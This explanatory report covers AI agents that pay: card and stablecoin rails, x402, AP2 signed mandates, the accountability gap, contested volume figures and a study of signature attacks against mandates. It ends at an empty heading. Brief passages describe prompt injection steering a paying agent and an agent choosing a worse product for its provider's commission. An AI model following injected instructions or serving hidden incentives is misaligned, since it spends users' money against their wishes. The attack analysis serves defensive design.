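# Payments made by AI agents: who is accountable when no person approves the transfer

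## How does an AI agent pay, and what is missing when no person approves the transfer?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for someone else. Some agents now spend money to book flights, renew subscriptions and buy data from other programs. The person or company an agent acts for is its principal, and the company that builds or runs the agent is the agent provider. In a typical consumer purchase, the principal is someone with a bank card, the agent provider is a company such as OpenAI, and the money goes to an online seller.

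Automatic payments existed before AI agents, but the software decided much less. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group of US retail banks, contrasts a standing order to pay the electric bill on the 15th with a request to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a teenager. A program can pay the bill by following a rule, but the agent has to decide which laptop to buy, where and when. In the laptop case, the consumer gave conditional permission in advance and takes no part when the payment goes through.

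For example, a user might ask an agent to book a refundable hotel room for under $300. The agent pays $280 for a room and reports the booking, but the room turns out to be non-refundable, and then the user's plans change. Whether anyone owes the user $280 depends on how the agent paid, what the user had approved and why the agent picked that room.

### How the money moves

Suppose first that the agent pays the hotel by card. The payment involves the user's bank (the issuer), the hotel's bank (the acquirer) and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network is the rail, the system that moves the money. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) describes the sequence, drawing on a Mastercard briefing for Federal Reserve analysts. The hotel's system sends the card details across the network to the issuer. Automated tests check that the card is valid,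 that the account is open and in good standing, and that it can cover the amount. Fraud controls run at several points. The hotel learns within seconds whether the payment is approved, but no money has moved yet. The hotel sends its approved transactions to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day. The network sorts them and works out what each bank owes, and the banks pay one another. The issuer then debits the user and the acquirer credits the hotel.

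An agent changes little in this sequence. It fills in the checkout page for the user. In some newer products it enters a token instead of the real card number, as Pogorelec explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The token is a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the hotel sees the real one. The issuer checks the card, the account and the risk of fraud, but not the hotel's cancellation terms.

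Now suppose the hotel takes stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, such as USDC for the US dollar. They are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. The agent pays from a wallet, which is software that holds a private key. Whoever controls the key can spend the money. The hotel's server answers the booking request with a price and payment details, and the agent's wallet signs a transfer of 280 USDC. Under x402, a payment protocol from Coinbase, a service called a facilitator can then check the signature and submit the transfer to the blockchain. Once the payment has gone through, the server confirms the room.

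In a card payment, the hotel uses the card details to pull money from the user's bank, whereas in a stablecoin payment the sender pushes the money, as the lawyers Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues point out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* The Consumer Bankers Association also compares what happens after a mistake with each payment method. Cards come with chargebacks, which are reversals through the card network after a dispute. Transfers over ACH, the US network for routine bank payments, have limited dispute rights. Stablecoin payments under x402 settle instantly and come with no dispute rights.

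### What a person's approval supplied

Authentication checks that a payment instruction came from the right person, device or key. Authorization is the principal's permission for the payment. Settlement is when the money moves and the payment becomes final. Card companies also use "authorization" for the issuer's reply to the seller, which is confusing because an issuer can approve a payment that the cardholder never permitted.

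In the glossary of the ESRB, the European Union's board for systemic financial risk, authentication covers both who a party is and what it has the authority to do. A shopper at a checkout who passes one check usually passes the other. But an AI agent with a valid key can be the agent it appears to be and still lack permission to book a particular hotel room.

Existing payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google leads. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, makes the same point and adds that today's infrastructure has limited support for authority delegated to software or for machine-readable consent.

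By clicking, the user consented to this room at this price. The click also left a record that the bank, the hotel and the user could consult later as evidence of that consent. Having to click gave a person one more chance to notice a mistake.

That last look can catch errors that nobody thought to forbid. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note from a US law firm, describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A traveller who saw the itinerary would probably not have approved it. But people also approve screens they have not read, and a screen showing only the hotel's name, the total and the card would give them no reason to reject the $280 room.

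### Three arrangements for approval

The simplest arrangement is for the person to approve each purchase. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, calls this the direct mode. The user sees the finished checkout and approves it on a screen that must be run by deterministic code, with no language model involved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet also works this way, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). It asks for a check such as Face ID before every purchase and keeps a record of what the user allowed. This arrangement preserves the user's consent, evidence of it and a final review, but it requires the user's attention for each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calls the result "a faster checkout button, not an agent" and expects the safeguard to disappear. Constantin reports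 that OpenAI also expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or period.

Alternatively, the person can approve a mandate in advance, which is a signed record of what the agent may buy, with limits such as price, seller and expiry. In AP2's autonomous mode, the user approves the limits, the agent later signs a finished checkout with its own key, and the seller and the payment companies verify that the checkout is within the limits. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* describes a similar scheme planned by Visa and OpenAI, in which users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. The user consents to a class of purchases, and software makes the final check using only the limits written in the mandate. A mandate for any hotel room under $300 would allow the nonrefundable $280 room, but the booking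 should fail if the mandate also requires a refundable rate in a form that the hotel's system can check.

In the third arrangement, the agent holds the key to a wallet and spends on its own from a balance the principal has deposited, say 500 USDC. This suits agents that make many tiny purchases, such as paying for data one request at a time. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, argue that card networks handle such traffic badly because each payment needs its own approval. Some wallets run code that checks every transaction before it is sent and can cap total spending or the rate of payments. Without such code, the balance is the only limit, and a valid signature proves that someone used the key but not that the principal wanted the payment. Klungness and colleagues describe platforms that also have some control over the money, because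 they hold or co-hold wallet keys or can pause and redirect payments.

The payment rail does not determine how a payment is authorized. AP2's published samples include an x402 payment with the user present, and a mandate can cover a card purchase as easily as a stablecoin one.

### The accountability gap

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Gamma Law that says an AI system has no legal personhood under US law. It cannot own property or take on obligations such as debt, and a court cannot order it to pay damages. Responsibility has to fall on a person or company, such as the user, developer or platform operator. The article calls this an accountability gap. The term is more useful if it refers only to cases where a payment is valid and complete, but no rule or record settles who is accountable for it.

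What the principal permitted is a matter of evidence. When someone claims that an agent exceeded its permission, Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. For the hotel room, that would mean the chat in which the user typed "refundable", any mandate, and the booking page as the agent read it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) gives a longer list of the information a market needs, including how the agent's action can be reconstructed afterwards.

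Even with perfect records, the parties need a rule for who bears the loss. Wagman names five candidates: a user whose instruction was unclear, an agent provider whose model misunderstood it, a seller whose own agent bargained the terms down, a platform that ranked the options, and a payment company that carried out the transfer. Wagman thinks no existing rule decides among them. Goodwin thinks US law settles part of this. In his reading, a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is mostly responsible for what follows in a dispute with the bank, but the statutes leave disputes between the user and the agent provider open. The Consumer Bankers Association and Klungness and colleagues are less confident about how responsibility is split between user and bank, because it is unclear how the consumer-protection rules apply when the third party is software.

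Whether anyone can get the money back depends on the payment rail and on who received the payment. A user may have complete evidence and a good claim against a thief but still have no way to retrieve 280 USDC. A card user may recover $280 through a chargeback without anyone establishing what the agent had permission to do. In that case, the hotel would probably absorb the loss even though it supplied the room it sold.

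### Five kinds of failure

Agents' payments go wrong for different reasons, and the reason often decides which of those questions is hard.

- Stolen credentials: someone else obtains the card token, password or private key and pays with it. The Consumer Bankers Association describes fake shopping agents that harvest bank logins for this purpose.
- A manipulated agent: the agent is genuine and its credentials are safe, but an outsider steers it. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or message, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Zhang and colleagues warn that the power to pay makes such attacks more damaging.
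- Misjudgment within limits: the purchase respects every limit the agent was given but is not what the principal wanted. This needs no attacker. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) attributes such departures to badly specified goals, lost context and fragile links between tools. Wagman's example is a family holiday within a $5,000 budget, with non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach.
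- Software error: the agent's connection drops after it pays, it tries again, and the user now has two rooms for $560. A stable identifier for each purchase, which Zhang and colleagues include in their model of a payment, lets the systems involved recognize the retry.
- A seller who does not deliver: the user arrives and the hotel has no room. On a blockchain the transfer can be final before the seller has done anything.

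The $280 booking is a borderline case of misjudgment within limits, because the user did specify "refundable". But if the systems that check payments received only the price cap, the purchase passed all their checks and still broke the user's instruction.

The agent could also have booked the room because it misread the terms, perhaps mistaking free date changes for a right to a refund, or because false text on a web page described the room as refundable. Or a thief could have used the agent's credentials to book it. If the user had set only a price cap, the payment record could look the same in each case, with a valid credential and $280 going to a hotel's account.

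Each case would lead to a different dispute. If the agent misread something, the user's dispute is mainly with the agent provider. If false text misled the agent, the dispute also involves whoever wrote it, who might be the hotel or a stranger who posted on a review site. In a theft, the user permitted nothing, but somebody still needs records from outside the payment system to tell the theft apart from an agent's bad choice.

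## How does an agent pay in stablecoins, and how much money moves this way?

Most stablecoin payments between programs go through x402, a protocol that Coinbase, a US crypto company, published in May 2025. It is named after the web status code 402, which means "Payment Required", just as 404 means a page was not found. Spark's *x402* dates the code to 1997, but no standard used it for nearly three decades. The Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, now oversees the protocol through an x402 Foundation with 40 member organizations, including American Express and Amazon Web Services.

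### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent that is booking the hotel wants a weather forecast first, and a weather service sells forecasts for half a cent each. Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide for developers, describes how such a purchase works:

1. The agent's software requests the forecast as it would request any web page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a header that gives the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain and the address to pay.
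3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for the payment, and the software repeats the request with the signed message attached.
4. The server passes the message to a facilitator, which checks that it is valid.
5. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, where the money moves.
6. The server sends the forecast and a confirmation of the payment.

The agent needs no account with the weather service. The documentation for Base, the Coinbase blockchain where most x402 payments settle, says of the signing step, "No human approval needed."

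The facilitator connects to the blockchain so the seller doesn't have to, and it pays the network fee for each transaction. It never holds the money. It cannot change the amount or the recipient, because either change would invalidate the signature. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 30 facilitators on Base, but Coinbase's alone handled 64% of the payments studied. Some facilitators check more than the signature. Circle, which issues USDC, screens both parties before its facilitator submits a payment.

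Sellers deliver at different points in the payment sequence. In Cloudflare's sequence the payment settles first, so a buyer could pay and receive nothing. In the one documented by Monad, another blockchain, the server sends the content after the facilitator's check and collects the money afterwards, so the payment could fail after the seller has delivered. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that does the work, waits for settlement and then hands over the result. That seller risks working for nothing, and the buyer still risks paying for a result that never arrives.

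### What the wallet signs

The signed message usually follows EIP-3009, a standard for tokens on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It lets the owner of some USDC sign a transfer and leave someone else to submit it. The message has six fields, as You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, explain. If the agent's wallet signs at noon, the fields for the weather forecast could be:

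| Field | Meaning | Value for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| from | The payer's address | The agent's wallet |
| to | The recipient's address | The weather service's wallet |
| value | The amount, in millionths of a USDC | 5,000 |
| validAfter | The start of validity | 0, meaning no earliest time |
| validBefore | The end of validity | 12:05 |
| nonce | A one-time number that the signer chooses | A random 32-byte number |

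When the facilitator submits the message, the USDC contract (the program on the blockchain that keeps the balances) checks the signature, the time and the nonce. If all three are valid and the wallet has enough money, the contract moves 5,000 units to the weather service and marks the nonce as used. A second submission of the same message fails, so the agent pays only once. But a retry that the agent signs with a new nonce counts as a separate payment. The signature also covers the blockchain and the token, so nobody can reuse it on another blockchain or for another token.

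Half a cent is a typical amount. The median was $0.0055 in a sample of 26,653 authorizations that You and colleagues took from Base. They put the network fee at about $0.0007 in November 2026, or about 14% of the forecast's price. The fixed part of a card fee would exceed the whole price.

Nothing in the six fields identifies the forecast, the user or the software that asked for the signature.

### Who holds the key, and what limits the spending

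A developer can keep the private key on the computer where the agent runs, but anyone who takes over that computer can spend the balance. A company can host the wallet instead. Base's documentation gives the example of Sponge Wallet. The agent sends Sponge the address of the paid service and an API key, which works like a password. Sponge detects the 402 reply, pays from the customer's wallet and returns the result. The agent does not need the private key, but anyone who has the API key can order payments.

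Some platforms hold wallets for many customers' agents and top them up from a single treasury, according to Ling and colleagues. Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402* reports that Ramp, which manages corporate spending for more than 70,000 businesses, added x402 wallets in August 2026. Agents can spend USDC from these wallets against a company budget, and nobody has to approve each transaction.

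A developer can put spending limits in the software that decides whether to sign a payment. The x402 developer kit lets developers run their own code before each payment (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025, *Introducing x402 V2*). That code could refuse any price above one cent, or a second payment to the same seller within a minute. These limits don't stop a thief who copies the signing key and signs payments with other software.

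A limit is harder to evade if the account is a program on the blockchain that checks every payment. Stellar, another blockchain, advertises such spending limits and approval rules. These still apply if someone steals the agent's key, unless that key can also change the rules.

### Batches, sessions and rival systems

A 14% fee is high for a half-cent payment, so several newer systems settle many small payments together. With Circle's nanopayments, the buyer deposits USDC once, and the agent signs an authorization similar to the one above for each purchase. Circle collects the authorizations, calculates the net amount each party owes and pays one network fee to settle each batch. The x402 team announced a similar option in May 2026, with signed vouchers that sellers redeem in batches.

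The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival standard from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, supports both stablecoins and ordinary currency (OpenZeppelin, 2026). According to the blockchain data company Dune, an agent starts a session by authorizing a spending limit, then makes small payments without a blockchain transaction for each one. Visa contributed a version for cards, and the payments firm Lightspark contributed one for Bitcoin's Lightning network. So far x402 has moved much more money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Circle's research group, puts the volume of the Machine Payments Protocol at about $270,000, against $6.1 million for x402 in its data.

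Grouping payments also means that the blockchain shows the deposit and the bulk settlement but not who bought which forecast. Circle or the seller keeps that record.

### The published totals

The x402 team published the first totals in December 2025, when Reppel and colleagues reported over 100 million payments since May but gave no dollar value. By April 2026, according to Spark, Coinbase's count had reached 165 million payments worth roughly $50 million, from 69,000 active agents. crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* cites Base for the same 165 million payments but more than 480,000 agents. The larger agent count is close to the 491,587 paying addresses that Ling and colleagues found on Base by June, so it may be a count of wallets, and one company can own thousands of wallets.

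Another common figure, $24 million, is unreliable because sources give different periods for it. Li and colleagues give it as the total for x402's first seven months. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* traces it to the x402.org website, which Bloomberg cited for the 30 days from 5 February to 7 March 2026. OpenZeppelin repeated it in July for "a recent 30-day period". Solana Compass found $24.24 million and 75 million payments on the same website for the 30 days to 24 August. A monthly total that barely changes in half a year suggests that the website was not updating. The August figure also conflicts with the data of Ramji and colleagues, who counted 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million on 16 blockchains over the 157 days to 26 August, after removing wallets that paid themselves.

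Levine compared three figures for agent payments in February and March in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The website gave $24 million, the data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchains, and filtering out wallets that paid themselves or cycled money between addresses reduced that to $1.6 million. Levine invests in crypto companies for the venture firm a16z, so he had little reason to understate the market's size.

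Estimates of the total moved through x402 since launch agree much more closely. Ling and colleagues found $53.1 million between September 2025 and June 2026, with $44.1 million on Base and $9.0 million on Solana. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon from May 2025 to September 2026. Both totals are close to Coinbase's $50 million. However, much of this money did not pay for anything.

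### Money that went in circles

Ling and colleagues traced where the paying wallets on Base got their money and where the recipients sent it. They classed a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if the money stayed inside a closed group of wallets. These made up 21% of payments and 54% of the total value. Another 64% of payments, with 17% of the value, moved within groups of linked wallets, most of which had a common source of funds. Only the remaining 15%, worth $12.8 million, reached anyone outside the groups the researchers could identify.

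Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. In the largest group of linked addresses, one address received 31.6 million payments worth $415,765 and returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the payers.

Making these payments costs almost nothing because the facilitator covers the network fee. Services with more payments also place higher in public rankings of x402 services. Daily volume fell sharply when Coinbase began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026. The fee may not explain the whole fall, since some of the large groups were shutting down in the same month.

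A common source of funds does not prove that a company was paying itself. A platform that tops up wallets for real customers would leave a similar trail, and Ling and colleagues allow for this by giving a range. The same 280 days on Base produce very different totals depending on what counts:

| Payments counted | Value |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by an address that has ever submitted a signed authorization | $42.3 billion |
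| Every signed USDC authorization | $772 million |
| Authorizations submitted by a known x402 facilitator | $44.1 million |
| The same, without fictitious payments | $20.3 million |
| The same, without payments inside linked groups | $12.8 million |
| Of these, payments to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue | $187,861 |

The value of independent purchases lies between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is probably too low because it excludes sellers outside the catalogue. But the catalogue shows little sign of a busy market. Its 25,163 listings on Base shared only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

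The looser counting rules produce some very large totals. Bitquery, a data company, counted 18.3 million signed USDC authorizations worth $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August 2026. Arbitrum, one of the five, had 90% of the money but only 1.9% of the payments. Its average payment was about $6,700, far more than a forecast costs.

The newest large dataset, from Ramji and colleagues, implies about $1.2 million a month in payments between March and August 2026. They removed wallets that paid themselves but not groups of linked wallets, so this is still an upper estimate of real purchases. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90 days to 21 June, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. Activity may also be moving to blockchains that these studies leave out. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger*, reports 8 million x402 payments on that blockchain in a single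 month.

Some of the money in these totals pays for ordinary services. Levine mentions Firecrawl, which sells web scraping at one cent per query to buyers who do not want a subscription. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which summarizes a report by the analytics firm Chainalysis, lists calls to AI models as the largest category of spending, followed by data and search. But in Hodge's monthly breakdown, much of the money in late 2025 went into speculative tokens, and most of it in the first half of 2026 went to a single payment contract.

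### Was the payer an AI agent?

Even a real purchase from an independent seller may not come from an AI agent. A simple script can request and pay for a forecast every hour, and so can an app operated by a person. The blockchain records only a USDC transfer with the six signed fields, not the request or the 402 reply. Sometimes the buyer's transfer doesn't show the seller either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agent registries, describes x402 payments that go first to a shared escrow contract, which pays the provider later in a separate transfer.

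An address does not correspond to one agent either. Several agents can share a wallet, as Ramji and colleagues point out, and one operator can run hundreds. Public registries let people declare that an address belongs to an agent, but Hodge found that most do not, and nobody verifies the claims.

Investigators of fake trading usually look for automatic activity, regular timing, identical small amounts and a common source of funds. Ling and colleagues explain that these signs are of little use here because an honest agent that buys data at a fixed price from a company-funded wallet shows all of them. Time of day is somewhat more informative. Wallets that paid advertised services were busier at some hours than others, while those in the fictitious group paid at nearly the same rate around the clock. A daily rhythm suggests that people's habits influence the payments, but it doesn't show whether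 those people are using an app or instructing an agent.

Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share anyway. He first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. His permissive test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. His strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money on the permissive test and 0.6% on the strict one, or roughly $1.9 million and $150,000 since May 2025. For 2026 he puts agents' spending at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is more consistent with the strict estimate.

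Both tests depend on the assumption that an agent shops around while a script keeps paying the same price. An agent that buys the same half-cent forecast every morning would fail, as Hodge acknowledges, and a script that calls several services at different prices could pass. The estimate also covers only x402, so it excludes what agents spend by card.

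## Does a signed mandate control the payment that follows?

The six signed fields of a stablecoin payment leave out what the agent is buying and what the user allowed. AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, puts that information in signed mandates. Its current version is 0.2, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance are developing it into an industry standard.

Older descriptions of AP2 use different names for the mandates. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, at launch the agent captured an intent mandate when the user requested an item, then a cart mandate that approved the final basket. A payment mandate carried the permission to the payment companies. The current AP2 specification has two types, the checkout mandate and the payment mandate, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to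 find, while a closed mandate covers one finished purchase. The old cart mandate is closest to a closed checkout mandate, and the old intent mandate to an open one. Papers from late 2026 still use the old names.

### What the two mandates record

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the purchase of a pair of gold sneakers as an example. The checkout mandate goes to the seller. Its open form lists the products the user would accept, the quantity and the permitted sellers. Its closed form contains the seller's signed checkout, which in this example gives the shoe, the size, a price of $199, standard shipping and 30-day returns.

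The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money: the seller's payment processor, the card network if there is one, and the credential provider, which is a digital wallet or other service that stores the user's payment methods. In the sample, the open form sets a maximum of $200 and names one seller. The closed form specifies the seller, the card and the amount, which is $199.

The payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout instead of listing the sneakers. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a document, and any change to the document produces a different hash. The processor can therefore confirm that a payment belongs to a particular checkout without reading the order.

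AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines further limits on the dates, the card, the total budget and how often the agent may pay. The checkout mandate has only two standard limits, on sellers and on items. Neither covers cancellation terms, which were the problem with the $280 hotel room. The mandate could list every acceptable refundable rate by its ID, but somebody would have to find those rates before the agent starts looking. A developer could instead define a new limit called "refundable", but a hotel whose software did not recognize it would have to treat it as failed. The hotel could then ask the user to approve the booking directly.

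The documentation defines the maximum price in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that follows the definition would either reject that number or read it as about one dollar.

### How the purchase works when the user is absent

If the user is present, the seller signs a finished checkout and the agent drafts both closed mandates. The user sees them on the approval screen, which AP2 calls a trusted surface. After the user passes a check such as a fingerprint scan, the trusted surface signs both.

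AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a longer sequence for a user who leaves before the agent has found anything:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that contain the limits.
2. The user reviews the limits on the trusted surface, which signs them. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the matching private key.
3. The user leaves. The agent picks a product, and the seller signs a checkout.
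4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and attaches the open ones.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's payment limits and issues a payment token.
6. The seller checks the order against the user's shopping limits and charges the token.
7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate matches the checkout. The processor and the seller each return a signed receipt.

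In the sneaker sample, the open mandate is valid for an hour, and the agent signs the payment 13 seconds after the user's approval.

The "user's signature" in step 2 may not come from the user's own key. AP2 allows the trusted surface to sign with a digital credential that an outside issuer gives the user. It also allows the agent provider to run the approval screen and sign with its own key. The sample uses a key labelled as the agent provider's. A mandate signed with the provider's key proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent. If the user and the provider later disagree about what the user approved, the main evidence comes from the provider.

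In step 6, the seller checks whether its own offer meets the buyer's conditions, so it also has an interest in the result. The seller can delegate this check to a payment processor, and anyone who later has the signed documents can repeat it.

Preventing repeat purchases depends partly on the agent's software. AP2's rules forbid the agent from using an open mandate for a second checkout unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If the mandate allows several purchases within a budget, whoever checks it has to keep a running total of spending.

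### What a valid chain proves

If all the signatures and hashes match, the chain shows that a trusted surface recorded approval of certain limits and that the agent's key then signed one particular checkout. It also shows that the seller offered those terms at that price and that the purchase met every limit in the mandate. For disputes, AP2 explains how to recompute the hashes and match each receipt to its mandate, but it does not specify how a dispute proceeds, how long anyone must keep the records or how the parties retrieve them.

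The chain for the hotel booking would contain the checkout that the hotel signed. If that checkout included the cancellation terms, it would show whether the hotel had described the room as refundable, but not why the agent chose the room.

The chain can't prove that the agent understood the user. The agent works out what the user wants and then drafts the mandate, so a misunderstanding can enter before anyone signs. Under AP2, the agent is supposed to repeat the task back to the user for approval, which helps only if the user reads it. After that, every choice within the mandate's limits is equally valid. If the mandate allows either of two pairs of shoes, the agent can pick the worse pair because its provider earns a commission on that pair, and all the signatures will still match. As Wagman points out, a signature cannot prove that the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of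 outside incentives.

AP2's own security notes assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and they treat every language model in the purchase as a potential attacker. This fits the tests in which researchers have manipulated AP2 agents. The notes claim only that limits cap the damage from a bad choice, while the FAQ in the same documentation presents signed mandates as the answer to purchases based on an AI model's hallucination. The security notes are more convincing, because a $200 limit stops an agent from spending $900 on sneakers but would not stop a purchase based on a hallucinated detail that no limit covers.

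### Who can refuse the payment

A mandate controls a payment only if someone checks it and can still stop the transfer. On a card network, the issuer can do this. You et al. describe an issuer that creates a token for one purchase and checks the seller, the amount and the expiry before any money moves.

But issuers can only check what they receive. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that sellers, issuers and networks do not routinely tell each other what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has drafted a framework for a shared record that they could all consult and update. It focuses on recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, where each company may see only part of the spending. Until a shared record like this is in use, many issuers will see an agent's payment without the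 mandate behind it.

When a payment is made on a blockchain, only the token contract checks it, and the contract does not check the mandate. A credential provider can compare the purchase with the mandate before the wallet signs. After that, anyone with a copy of the signature can take any action it permits, including actions the mandate forbids.

### The authority gap

You and colleagues, four researchers at the University of Notre Dame, call this difference the authority gap. They treat a mandate M as a set of permitted histories, where a history is a sequence of blockchain transactions. Auth(M) is the set that the mandate permits. A signature σ, made under payment method K, lets its holders bring about a set of histories that the researchers write as Auth_K(σ). The gap is whatever belongs to the second set and not to the first:

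Ex(M, σ) = Auth_K(σ) \ Auth(M)

The researchers call a signature "mandate-exact" if it permits only what the mandate permits. Suppose a mandate permits a single payment of 10 USDC, and the user signs an allowance of 10 USDC for the seller. The seller could then withdraw 5 USDC twice. The total matches the mandate, but the mandate never permitted two payments, so the signature is not mandate-exact.

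The researchers sort the most important violations into nine classes:

| Class | Violation |
|---|---|
| Payee | The money goes to someone other than the seller |
| Overdraw | One transfer exceeds the agreed amount |
| Total | Several transfers together exceed the agreed amount |
| Late | A transfer happens after the mandate expires |
| Redeemer | Someone other than the chosen facilitator submits the payment |
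| Order | The seller accepts the payment for a different order at the same price |
| Chain | A transfer happens on a different blockchain |
| Residual | The signature still permits transfers after the agreed payment |
| Revoke | A transfer happens after the payer has cancelled |

### Twelve ways to authorize a payment

The study then compares 12 ways for a wallet to authorize a payment. The oldest is an allowance, which lets a named spender withdraw tokens from the payer's wallet. A permit creates an allowance through a signature. EIP-3009, the standard behind most x402 payments, has a transfer version that anyone may submit and a receive version that only the recipient may submit. Permit2 is a contract from the crypto company Uniswap. The payer first gives Permit2 an allowance, usually unlimited, and then signs individual payments.

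Two of the configurations use a separate contract to receive the money. One uses Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, an escrow system already in use, and the other uses MandateLock, the researchers' own design.

| Configuration | Classes left open | Who can submit the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance, exact amount | Payee, late, order | The named spender |
| Allowance, unlimited | Payee, overdraw, total, late, order, residual | The named spender |
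| Permit | Payee, late, order | The named spender |
| EIP-3009 transfer, as in x402 | Redeemer, order | Anyone with the signature |
| EIP-3009 receive | Order | The seller |
| Permit2, basic | Payee, order | The named spender |
| Permit2, seller named | Redeemer, order | Anyone with the signature |
| Permit2, seller, order and facilitator named | None | The facilitator |
| EIP-3009 transfer with a hash of the terms | Redeemer | Anyone with the signature |
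| EIP-3009 receive with a hash of the terms | None | The seller |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | None | The facilitator |
| MandateLock | None | The facilitator |

The x402 method does fairly well in this comparison because the signature fixes the recipient and the amount. But with a basic Permit2 payment, a compromised facilitator can choose a new recipient. A permit's deadline limits when the spender can create the allowance, but not when the spender can withdraw the money.

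To test these results, You and colleagues copied the live contract code from Base to a local machine. For each configuration, they generated 300 random mandates and tried one attack from each class on each mandate. Two of the 108 combinations of configuration and attack class did not apply, leaving 106 combinations and 31,800 trials. The attacks succeeded every time in 20 combinations and failed every time in the other 86, exactly as the researchers had worked out from the contracts' rules. All 3,600 honest payments went through correctly.

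All 300 mandates in each combination gave the same result, so the researchers recommend reading the trials as 106 checks. They wrote both the predictions and the attacks, and they acknowledge that one failed attack does not prove that all others would fail. Still, the successful attacks show that the gaps exist in the real contract code.

### Two orders at the same price

A research service sells company reports for $5 each. An agent orders one report on a shipping firm and another on a bank, and its wallet signs a payment for the shipping report:

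| Signed field | Payment for the shipping report | Would it also fit the bank report? |
|---|---|---|
| from | The agent's wallet | Yes |
| to | The research service's wallet | Yes |
| value | 5,000,000 (5 USDC) | Yes |
| validAfter and validBefore | The next five minutes | Yes, if the agent orders both in that time |
| nonce | A random number | Yes, because it has no connection to either order |

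The payment settles, and the service receives 5 USDC from the agent's wallet. If its server checks only the recipient and the amount, the agent's software could present the same payment with both orders and get two reports for $5. The buyer can also lose, because a program that relays the messages could attach the payment to the bank report even though the user's mandate covered only the shipping report. The USDC contract would process the payment the same way, and its record would fit either order.

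A service can avoid this by recording which nonce arrived with which order, but many apparently do not. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Huang et al., cited in You et al.) found that most x402 deployments check only the recipient and the amount.

The other solution is to tie the nonce to the order. The wallet sets the nonce, so it can replace the usual random number with a hash of the mandate's terms, including the seller, the amount, the expiry and the order number. The hash for the shipping report might begin with 41d7 and the one for the bank report with c80e. The signature covers the nonce, so changing it afterwards would make the signature invalid.

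Now the agent's software presents the shipping payment to get the bank report. The service hashes its own quote for the bank report and gets c80e. The payment on the blockchain has the hash 41d7, so the service refuses to send the report. In the trials, this change alone reduced successful order attacks from 300 out of 300 to none, and the median network cost stayed the same.

The seller has to check the nonce, because the USDC contract will accept any unused one. Two identical purchases also need different order numbers. Otherwise they would produce the same hash, and the contract would reject the second payment as a repeat.

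You et al. recommend tying each payment to its order in both protocols. In x402, the buyer's software would put a hash of the seller's payment terms in the nonce. In AP2, the hash of the approved cart would go into the payment signature as well as the chain of mandates. A valid stablecoin payment would then be evidence of which order it paid for.

### How exposed are today's payments?

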